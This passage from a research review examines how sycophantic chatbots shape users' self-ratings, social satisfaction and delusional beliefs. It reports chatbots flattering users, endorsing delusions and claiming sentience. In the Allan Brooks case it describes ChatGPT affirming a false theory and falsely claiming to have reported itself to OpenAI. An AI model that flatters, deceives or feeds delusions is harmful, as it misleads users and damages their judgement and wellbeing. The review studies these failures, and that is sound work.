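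The researchers also analysed the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. These messages are stronger evidence than ratings because writing an apology is closer to actually apologizing.

#### Tone and source

In the first experiment, half the participants received a reply in the style of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there", and the other half received the same content in a neutral, machine-like style. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Replies that took the participant's side still had their effect when the tone was neutral.

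However, the two versions of the sycophantic reply differed only in tone. Participants who got the neutral version still read that they had done nothing wrong, which suggests that developers can't solve the problem by making an assistant less friendly. The result doesn't show what happens when an assistant declines to take sides, but that might not be enough either, because the researchers found that people often interpreted "neutral" replies as approval.

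In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system, although AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but its approval affected their judgements about as much as the supposed person's did. So even if adults discount praise they know comes from a machine, as suggested earlier, it may still influence them. Approval had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

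#### What the critical chatbot contributed

These experiments had no neutral comparison group, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Every participant heard either that they were right or that they were wrong, and none talked about cats and dogs instead. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of approval and criticism. Approval may have made people more self-righteous, or criticism may have made them more apologetic. If criticism caused most of the difference, it would be more accurate to say that sycophantic chatbots fail to make people reconsider than that they make people worse.

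Reddit readers had agreed that the person in the imagined conflict was in the wrong, which gives a standard for judging participants' self-ratings. The live chats had no such standard, because the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts in which a reasonable person could support either side. Some participants must have behaved quite well, and half of those would have talked to a chatbot instructed to consider their actions unjustified and morally unacceptable. Feeling guiltier would have made their self-ratings less accurate. The live experiment shows that a chatbot can shift people's judgement of their own conduct, but not that the people who felt more in the right were the ones who were mistaken.

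An exploratory analysis suggests that the sycophantic version had its effect by rarely mentioning the other person's point of view. Fewer than 10% of its replies raised it, and the critical version did so much more often. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that selective facts changed people's political attitudes more than validation did. If the man at Christmas reads only about his own good intentions, he may never think about his sister-in-law. An assistant could give him her side without condemning him, though no group in these experiments got that kind of reply.

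The belief that one was right in a single quarrel is also narrower than most beliefs that make up a self-concept. A person can think they handled Christmas well and still consider themselves rather selfish. Only one of the questions, about changing aspects of oneself, came close to asking participants what kind of person they were. People probably form their opinion of themselves as a brother or a friend from many such episodes, and a chatbot that excuses each one could eventually change that opinion, but these experiments measured only one episode.

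### Self-descriptions that move toward the chatbot's

A chatbot might also change how people see themselves without judging them. When two people talk, each may start to describe their own personality as a little more like the other's. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also happens when a person talks with a chatbot.

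Researchers recruited 110 adults in the United States and analysed data from the 92 who completed the study. Participants rated themselves on 20 traits before and after talking to GPT-4o with its default personality. Twelve traits were favourable, such as cheerful and trustworthy, and eight were unfavourable, such as stingy and vain. They used a slider from 0% ("not at all") to 100% ("extremely"). The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal topics, such as an accomplishment they were proud of, and the other half to discuss impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

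To measure the chatbot's traits, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. The answers were consistent, though it is debatable whether they amount to a personality. Across the traits, the answers had a correlation of 0.95 with how participants described the chatbot.

#### The distance measure

The researchers then calculated how far each participant's self-description was from GPT-4o's. They took the difference on each trait, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and added up the results:

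D(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₂₀ − y₂₀|

Here x is the participant's set of 20 ratings and y is GPT-4o's, with each rating a number from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 20 if they are complete opposites. A participant's alignment is the distance before the conversation minus the distance after it, so a positive number means their ratings moved closer to GPT-4o's.

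The example below shows how this works with three traits, using an imaginary participant whose ratings equal the averages for the whole sample.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Participant before | Participant after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.785 | 0.608 | 0.636 | 0.177 | 0.149 |
| Stingy | 0.095 | 0.354 | 0.293 | 0.259 | 0.198 |
| Organized | 0.681 | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.069 |
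| Total | | | | 0.499 | 0.416 |

This participant's alignment is 0.499 − 0.416, or 0.083. They moved toward GPT-4o on cheerfulness and stinginess and slightly away from it on being organized.

#### What changed

Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance over all 20 traits fell from 4.19 to 3.83, a drop of a little under two points per trait on the 100-point slider. Among people who discussed impersonal topics, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant (*p* = 0.026).

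Most participants who discussed personal topics didn't notice the change in their self-ratings, with 33 of 46 reporting no change in how they saw themselves. Fewer than 1% of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the 20 traits, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the change did not come solely from explicit feedback. But they searched for the trait words themselves, so they would have missed a chatbot strongly approving of someone's holiday or career without using those words.

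Alignment tended to be greater after longer conversations (*r* = 0.25), though Li and colleagues do not claim that length caused it. More exposure may have more influence, but participants could leave after five minutes if they had completed at least ten turns, so the length was partly their choice. Someone in a good mood might both keep chatting and rate themselves as more cheerful afterwards.

Participants who discussed personal topics also became more similar to one another. Across all 1,035 possible pairs of these 46 people, the average distance within a pair fell from 5.32 to 5.07. This is the most troubling possibility in the study, because millions of people talk to the same few models. If each of them moved slightly toward the same personality, people in general would describe themselves more alike. But the statistical test treated the pairs as independent, even though each participant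 appears in 45 of them, so the result is less certain than the very small *p*-value suggests.

#### Alignment or a rosier self-description

On 16 of the 20 traits, GPT-4o rated itself more favourably than participants had, on average, rated themselves before the conversation. For example, it rated itself as more cheerful, confident and outgoing, and as less jealous, cranky and vain. So if a pleasant chat simply led people to describe themselves more favourably, their self-ratings would have moved toward GPT-4o's on most traits even if its personality had no effect.

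Participants had rated themselves more favourably than GPT-4o did on the other four traits, so these ratings should have fallen if participants were becoming more like the chatbot and risen if they were just describing themselves more favourably. The averages for loyalty and affection fell, while those for generosity and being organized rose. All four changes were tiny, and they don't favour either explanation. The study therefore shows that self-descriptions moved in GPT-4o's direction, but not that GPT-4o's particular traits were the reason.

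This would be easy to test with a less agreeable chatbot. If people started to describe themselves as cranky and disorganized after talking to a cranky, disorganized chatbot, a good mood would be an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the chatbot's personality.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. People who give an unusually extreme answer the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, because the extreme answer was partly chance. Someone who rated themselves on a bad morning as far less cheerful than GPT-4o would probably move closer to it even without the conversation. Across a whole sample, though, other people should drift away from the chatbot and roughly cancel this out, unless second answers are generally more careful or more moderate. In that case, everyone would move toward the middle and become more similar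 to one another.

The people who discussed impersonal topics also filled in the questionnaire twice, so they offer a partial check. Their distance fell by 0.16, a little under half as much as in the personal group. If that much of the change would have happened anyway, about 0.2 remains over 20 traits, or one point per trait on the slider. A group that completed the questionnaire twice without talking to a chatbot would have been a better check. A larger sample would also have helped, because with 46 people in each group, a few unusual participants could change the result considerably.

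### What one session can and cannot show

A single-session experiment can reliably show that one kind of conversation leads to different self-ratings than another. Researchers assign the chatbots at random, so people with a high opinion of themselves can't skew the results by choosing a flattering one. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the tone or the facts. If they compare groups that get agreement, disagreement or an unrelated conversation, and collect self-ratings before and after, they can tell which groups' ratings changed and in which direction. If participants also take a test of the ability they are rating, researchers can tell whether their self-ratings became more accurate.

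Refinements of this kind can't show how long a change lasts, because participants rated themselves within minutes of the conversation. Cognitive drift predicts that many of these effects would fade as people returned to their families and jobs. Li and colleagues describe the alignment they found as a short-term shift, although they think it could persist and accumulate with repeated conversations.

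A single-session experiment can also miss harm that develops later. In Mueller and Dweck's experiments, the type of praise affected children's enjoyment and persistence only after they had failed at something, and none of these chatbot experiments followed flattered users through a setback. If the bookkeeper rates her writing two points higher the evening she talks to a sycophantic assistant, she could just enjoy the boost briefly, or she could find her first rejection letter harder to take.

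We also can't learn the effects of regular use from one session. Over time, a user might tire of agreement and stop noticing it, or might lose touch with people who would disagree. Real users choose when and what to ask. They often turn to an assistant just after a quarrel, when they are upset and have heard only their own side, whereas participants in the live chats were paid to recall an old conflict.

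A brief effect can still have lasting consequences. If the man at Christmas feels in the right for only an hour, but spends that hour writing to his brother, his brother will still have the message after the feeling fades. To learn whether the feeling lasts, researchers have to bring people back, as one team did when it gave people advice from a flattering chatbot for three weeks.

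## Three weeks of advice from a flattering chatbot

People who received three weeks of personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher than people who used a neutral one. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, of whom 1,364 took part in the three-week study. When participants compared themselves with the average person, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 0.06 standard deviations higher than users of the neutral one (*p* = 0.263). When they compared themselves with specific people in their lives, the difference was 0.11 (*p* = 0.080).

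The researchers recruited American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems with a version of GPT-4o, while the fourth used no chatbot and only filled in the first and last surveys. The sycophantic version agreed with participants and supported their reasoning. The neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging version questioned participants' views and gave counterarguments. All three had the same instructions about tone. For the neutral version, the researchers used a second pass to remove any validation left in each reply.

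Participants in the chatbot groups were asked to have 12 conversations, four a week, each lasting 7 to 20 turns, and about 84% completed all 12. They chose from 16 topics in which someone had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help or neglecting sleep. The researchers wanted situations where approval could do harm and where a sycophantic chatbot would differ most from a neutral one.

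### Which effects the results rule out

It would be easy to conclude from these figures that the flattery had no effect on self-evaluation. But a *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the two chatbots had the same effect, so a high one means only that chance could explain the result. A 95% confidence interval is more useful here, because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Readers can work out an approximate interval from *d* and *p* alone:

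1. Look up *p* in a table of the normal curve to find *z*, the number of standard errors between the result and zero.
2. Divide *d* by *z* to get the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of *d*.

For the comparison with the average person, a *p*-value of 0.263 corresponds to a *z* of 1.12. The standard error is 0.06 ÷ 1.12, or about 0.054, and 1.96 times that is about 0.11.

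| Participants compared themselves with | *d* | *p* | *z* | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average person | 0.06 | 0.263 | 1.12 | 0.054 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Specific people in their lives | 0.11 | 0.080 | 1.75 | 0.063 | −0.01 to 0.23 |

The published values of *d* have only two decimal places, so the ends of these intervals could be off by about 0.01. The calculation also assumes that the researchers did not adjust these *p*-values for the number of tests they ran, although they did adjust those for some other outcomes. If they adjusted these too, the true intervals are narrower.

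The first interval narrowly excludes 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. If the true effect were 0.17, the average user of the sycophantic chatbot would rate herself higher than about 57% of the people who used the neutral one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of 0.1 is quite possible, and so is a slightly negative one. The second interval extends beyond 0.2, so the sycophantic chatbot could have had a small effect on how people saw themselves relative to their friends and family.

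That wouldn't necessarily mean that they thought better of themselves, because a participant's rating of herself relative to her sister also goes up if she thinks less of her sister.

An average near zero can also result from changes that cancel out, as it did in the museum experiment, where children with low and high self-esteem reacted to inflated praise in opposite ways. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their main results didn't depend on participants' social ties, agreeableness or earlier trust in AI advice, but their checks did not include self-esteem.

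### Feeling supported without thinking better of oneself

The sycophantic chatbot had clearer effects on how supported people felt. In the first of the shorter studies, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on and rated how important four kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. In the second, 391 people discussed such a situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave them. Of the four kinds, esteem support (validation and recognition of a person's strengths) is the closest to praise.

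| Kind of support | Valued more from people than from AI (*d*) | Sycophantic chatbot rated above neutral one (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Participants found the sycophantic chatbot best at giving emotional and esteem support, the kinds people mainly want from those close to them. The differences for informational support, such as practical advice, were not significant.

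The effect on esteem support, 0.73, is about twelve times the effect on how people rated themselves against the average person after three weeks. The two figures come from different studies, and the first measures people's opinion of the chatbot, the second their opinion of themselves. Still, the comparison is some evidence that people can feel a chatbot recognizes their strengths without changing their minds about how they compare with others. The bookkeeper might say that her assistant appreciates her writing and still consider herself an average writer. Swann's work would predict something similar for praise that doesn't fit what a person already believes.

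In the three-week study, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one, and the feeling grew over the 12 sessions even though the chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations. Feeling understood by other people tends to go with benefits to how people see themselves and their relationships, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no similar benefits from the sycophantic chatbot. Its users felt no better understood by other people than the neutral group did (*d* = −0.08) and were no higher in intellectual humility (*d* = 0.01), roughly the willingness to accept that one may be wrong.

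They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Their average rating was 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so the change was in how they felt about that time.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged other people. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not, on its own, account for the drop.

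This explanation is plausible, but the gap depends partly on how well people feel their friends understand them. People who are unhappy with their social lives probably also feel less understood by their friends, so the gap and satisfaction would be related whatever the chatbot did. Random assignment supports the finding that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction, but it gives much weaker support to this explanation.

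The word "effortful" in the paper's title comes from another of the shorter studies, in which 592 people had one conversation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot about a personal situation. They then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood than those who had used the neutral one (*d* = 0.18), and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). The study did not follow participants into any real conversation.

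These social effects matter for the self-concept because friends and relatives provide much of the other evidence people have about themselves. Over the three weeks, participants generally still preferred to ask people close to them for advice rather than the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19).

### Which chatbot people choose

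In the last study, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, which were unlabeled and came in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

People who chose the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In the earlier experiments on politics, people had seen disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, so it is mildly encouraging that some people valued disagreement for its objectivity when they could compare all three chatbots.

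Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect them from sycophancy, and that developers will mostly have to change the models. The result supports this for the majority who preferred the sycophantic chatbot. But 45% chose one of the others, and three turns are too few to show what people would want after a month.

People's early impressions of a chatbot can differ from their later ones. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions were warm and encouraged a personal relationship with the user, while others were cold and formal. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points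 more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Participants tiring of the warm versions accounted for about half of this change, and their growing to like the cold ones accounted for the rest.

Participants nevertheless became more attached. They reported more sadness about conversations ending as the month went on, and this sadness grew faster among those with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something after they enjoy it less. They also point out that developers who train models on people's immediate preferences will overestimate how much users will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

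### Why three weeks might differ from one conversation

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that one short conversation about politics inflated people's ratings of themselves relative to the average person. This contradicts the three-week result only if the increase was larger than about 0.17 standard deviations, because a smaller increase would fall within the three-week study's interval.

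One difference between the studies is the comparison group. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot, whereas the political experiments and Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels included chatbots that disagreed with people or criticized them. In an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Compared with a neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes it more likely that the critical chatbot caused much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. It doesn't refute their findings, because people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

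Researchers could use the three-week study's public data to test this explanation further, because the study also had a challenging group. If criticism lowers self-ratings, the sycophantic and challenging groups should differ by more than 0.06. If the inflation in the political experiments was measured against people who talked about cats and dogs, the comparison group would explain less, since those conversations didn't challenge anyone's views either.

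The topics also differed. A chatbot's agreement about immigration may make someone feel intelligent and well informed, but reassurance about neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend gives them less reason to think they are smarter or kinder than average. Discussing a dozen questionable decisions might also remind people of their faults. This would not create a difference between the two groups in the three-week study, since both had the same list of topics, but it could make praise less likely to raise anyone's self-ratings.

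The timing of the surveys may matter as much. Hedrih reports that participants in the political experiments answered questions before and after a single short discussion. Ibrahim and colleagues measured self-ratings only at the beginning and end of the three weeks. If a participant's self-rating rose after the first conversation but returned to normal by the second week, her two surveys would look the same as those of someone who was never affected. Cognitive drift predicts this kind of return.

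Another possibility is that people get used to praise. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found warm chatbots less engaging over time, and compliments could lose their effect on self-ratings in the same way. There is little sign of this in the three-week study, though. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, while measures such as their mood after a conversation stayed level or fell only slightly. But they may have got used to the compliments and still liked feeling understood.

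If the effect of each conversation fades but the next is just as strong, someone who uses an assistant every night could have an inflated view of herself each evening and a normal one by lunchtime. If she gets used to praise, even the evening boost would shrink. Surveys at the start and end of three weeks can't distinguish either pattern from no effect. Kirk and colleagues used a more informative design, in which another 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later. Researchers could compare self-ratings between a group like this and one that has repeated conversations to find out whether the later conversations add to the effect of the first.

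The three-week study could also understate the effect of commercial assistants, many of which remember their users. Its chatbots started each conversation afresh, so they could not learn from earlier ones what a participant liked to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving models a profile of the user from memory often made them agree with the user more. The increase was 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the effect varied between models.

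### What other long trials measured

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, directly tested the effects of personalization. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had information from a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

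The researchers measured only one part of the self-concept as an outcome, self-efficacy, which is people's general confidence in their abilities. Before and after the five days, participants rated three statements such as "I can usually solve even challenging and complex tasks well" on a five-point scale. Personalization made little or no difference. The group whose chatbot had a memory ended up 0.05 points lower than the group with no personalization (standard error 0.04, 95% interval about −0.13 to 0.03), and the group with the survey-based chatbot was almost identical to the group with no personalization.

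But all three groups got advice from a chatbot, so we can't tell by comparing them whether the advice itself changed self-efficacy. Five days of advice might have made everyone a little more or less confident in solving problems alone. The researchers also did not deliberately make any of the chatbots flattering, and they did not measure self-esteem or how people rated themselves against others.

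This trial illustrates how a result can depend on when researchers ask. After the first session, people with personalized chatbots were less willing to act on the advice than people without personalization (*d* = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the survey). Their willingness increased over the five days, and the group with the survey-based chatbot caught up considerably. A single-session experiment would have found only the initial reluctance. The cause of that reluctance is unclear, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalize replies may have put people off.

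Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, came closer to testing self-esteem. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The DeepMind trial had no such comparison group without a chatbot. They measured self-esteem with the widely used Rosenberg questionnaire but did not include it among the five outcomes in their planned tests, which concerned loneliness, the desire for company, social health, the effects on relationships and how human the chatbot seemed. Overall, using Replika made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships.

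The longest of these trials, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, did not measure whether using a chatbot changed how people evaluated themselves. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether the topics were personal. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, closeness to them, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut down. Participants also completed a short personality questionnaire, but the researchers used it to look for characteristics that might affect the other results.

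The questions on emotional dependence were about needing the chatbot to be available and feeling empty when it was distant, not about self-worth that depends on its approval. A person could have either without the other, for example by needing the chatbot's approval of every paragraph they write while feeling no affection for it. A month of conversations on personal topics could therefore have changed how participants saw themselves, and their answers to these questions would not have shown it.

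People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial and more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their initial scores. Participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have caused the extra use rather than the reverse. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the trial, and those who left may have responded differently. Those who stayed spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so the trial provides no direct evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

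## Users who were told they were exceptional

Most people in these trials talked to a chatbot for minutes a day. Outside the trials, some users have talked to one for hours a day over several weeks and come to believe that they had made a historic discovery or had a special mission. These beliefs, which psychiatrists call grandiose, are the most extreme changes in self-concept that researchers have linked to chatbots.

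### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, spent about 300 hours in May 2025 discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. The conversation ran to more than a million words. Fortune (2025) reported that Brooks had no history of mental illness. Milton (2026) reconstructed the case in *Man vs. Machine* for the magazine Toronto Life.

The conversation began on May 6, after Brooks and his eight-year-old son watched a video about pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT what mathematicians are really finding when they work out more digits, and remarked that mathematics seemed like a 2D approach to a 4D world. The chatbot called this "incredibly insightful". Within 36 messages, it told him that the most advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper" what he had just said.

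When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, the chatbot replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Brooks had always felt capable of more than he had achieved, so in Higgins's terms the chatbot was telling him that he was already his ideal self.

Over the next few days, the chatbot named the theory "chronoarithmics" and guided him through writing code he didn't understand. It then claimed the theory had broken the encryption protecting banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, among others. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he also believed his formula could power a levitation beam. By the middle of the month, he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, barely eating, and looking out for government agents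 when he took his son to school.

Brooks had doubts throughout, and he tried repeatedly to check what he was hearing.

| What Brooks did | What he heard |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT, many times, whether he was crazy | He was not |
| Sent screenshots to four old friends | They were curious and enthusiastic |
| Asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-play | It was not, and he was onto something real |
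| Wrote to officials and cryptography experts | One expert sent him some puzzles, then stopped replying |
| Asked Google's Gemini about the theory, in leading terms | If it worked, he would be a modern Einstein |
| Told ChatGPT that his brother suspected delusions of grandeur | A long explanation of why his brother was wrong |
| Asked Gemini again on May 24, as a neutral hypothetical | The chance that it was real was "approaching 0%" |

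Few of these checks could have exposed the error. ChatGPT was assessing its own claims, and Brooks's friends couldn't judge the mathematics. Gemini's first answer was true, since anyone who had really done all this would be a genius, but it didn't help establish whether Brooks had done it. His brother told him to snap out of it, but by then Brooks trusted the chatbot more.

After Gemini's second answer, Brooks spent half an hour copying each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT admitted the theory was false. It also claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI's staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs, found that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT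 responds to distress.

Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools on one of the conversations, which had more than 200 messages. They classed 86% of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. Much of the story comes from Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, but the chatbot's messages to him are on record.

### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Nine of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and four believed that they had supernatural powers. The sample of people is small, despite the large number of messages. Dupré (2026) reported the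 research to a wider public in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots were doing, which they later cut to 28. They then had a Gemini model read every message, along with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well each relevant code fitted. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

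One code, "grand significance", covers claims that the user or their ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. Ordinary compliments don't count, so the code would apply if an assistant told the bookkeeper she was destined to change literature, but not if it told her that her story was wonderful. On average across the 19 users, 37.5% of the chatbot's messages matched this code. In 3.6%, the chatbot claimed that other people admired or would admire the user.

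The 37.5% is probably too high. To test the coding, the researchers rated 20 messages for each code themselves. Of the 20 for grand significance, the Gemini model had applied the code to 13, but most of the human raters agreed on only 4 of those. If that proportion held across all the logs, the true figure would be about 12%, though 13 messages are far too few for a reliable correction. The human raters also often disagreed with each other on this code. Even at 12%, the chatbot would have described the user or their ideas as momentous in about one message in eight.

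### Longer conversations

To see how each code related to conversation length, Moore and colleagues estimated the following equation for each one:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message matches the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over) + error

Raising *e* to the power of β₁ gives the ratio of the number of messages that follow a message matching the code to the number that follow one that doesn't. If β₁ is 0.7, for example, the ratio is about 2. The ratio was above 2 for expressions of romantic interest and above 1.5 for chatbot messages claiming or implying sentience. Grand significance was also among the seven codes most strongly linked to longer conversations.

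This doesn't show that grand praise keeps people talking, because the equation accounts for how far along a conversation is but not for its subject. Someone who asks for a recipe may leave after four messages, while a conversation about the nature of the universe can go on for days and gives a chatbot more reason to mention destiny. A long conversation could also make a chatbot more likely to say such things.

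*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this second possibility by replaying 589 excerpts from the same group's logs to newer models, with varying amounts of the earlier conversation included. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 endorsed or encouraged delusions more often as the history grew longer, by about four percentage points for every 100 extra messages. The effect on sycophancy was too small to distinguish from zero, so length seems to make some of these replies more likely, but not flattery in particular.

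The newer models also did better overall. When the researchers replayed the excerpts, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies. The rate in the original logs was 86.2%, but this is a less fair comparison because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new replies would look better.

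#### Who leads and who follows

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 19 users to test whether chatbots only echo delusions or also reinforce them. They classified each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each message that did so raised the odds of another from the user or the chatbot, and how quickly that effect faded. A model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

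A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly at first, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This influence nearly tripled, on average, the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion again. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

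This may help explain why questioning ChatGPT mid-conversation didn't work for Brooks. A new conversation with another chatbot had no such history. But starting fresh wasn't enough by itself, since Gemini also encouraged him when he asked a leading question.

### How a rational user can become certain

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even a careful thinker could come to believe all this. The model's imaginary user is Bayesian, meaning that she changes her confidence in a belief by exactly the amount that each new piece of evidence justifies.

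Suppose that the bookkeeper wonders whether she is an exceptional writer, that she is not, and that she starts out 50% confident that she is. There are many facts about her writing, some favourable and some not. If she were exceptional, 60% of them would be favourable. Since she isn't, only 40% are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She tells the chatbot what she thinks. The more confident she is that she is exceptional, the more likely she is to say so.
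2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts about her writing, chosen at random.
3. It mentions one of them. An impartial chatbot picks either at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports what she has just said.
4. She updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

In the last step, she multiplies the odds that she is exceptional by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4) after each favourable fact and divides them by 1.5 after each unfavourable one. Her confidence therefore depends only on how many more favourable than unfavourable facts she has heard.

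| Favourable facts minus unfavourable ones | Odds that she is exceptional | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

An impartial chatbot would mention a favourable fact in 40% of rounds, so she would gradually learn the truth. Now suppose the chatbot is sycophantic but never lies. When she says she is exceptional, it can support her unless both facts are unfavourable, so she hears a favourable one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). When she says she isn't, she hears a favourable one only if both facts are favourable, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

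At 50% confidence, these average 40%, the same as with the impartial chatbot. But as her confidence rises, she says more often that she is exceptional, and so hears more favourable facts. Above about 71% confidence, most of what she hears is favourable and she tends to drift further from the truth. An early run of three favourable facts takes her past that point. Her arithmetic is correct and every fact is true, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose the facts at random.

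Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent facts, half of the simulated users became this confident. This happened less often when the chatbot was restricted to true facts, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot.

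Warning users also helped but didn't solve the problem. The simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic could spot and discount constant flattery, but they had more trouble when it flattered them only some of the time. They also found selective truths harder to detect than made-up claims. Similarly, Brooks called ChatGPT a "hype man" but carried on.

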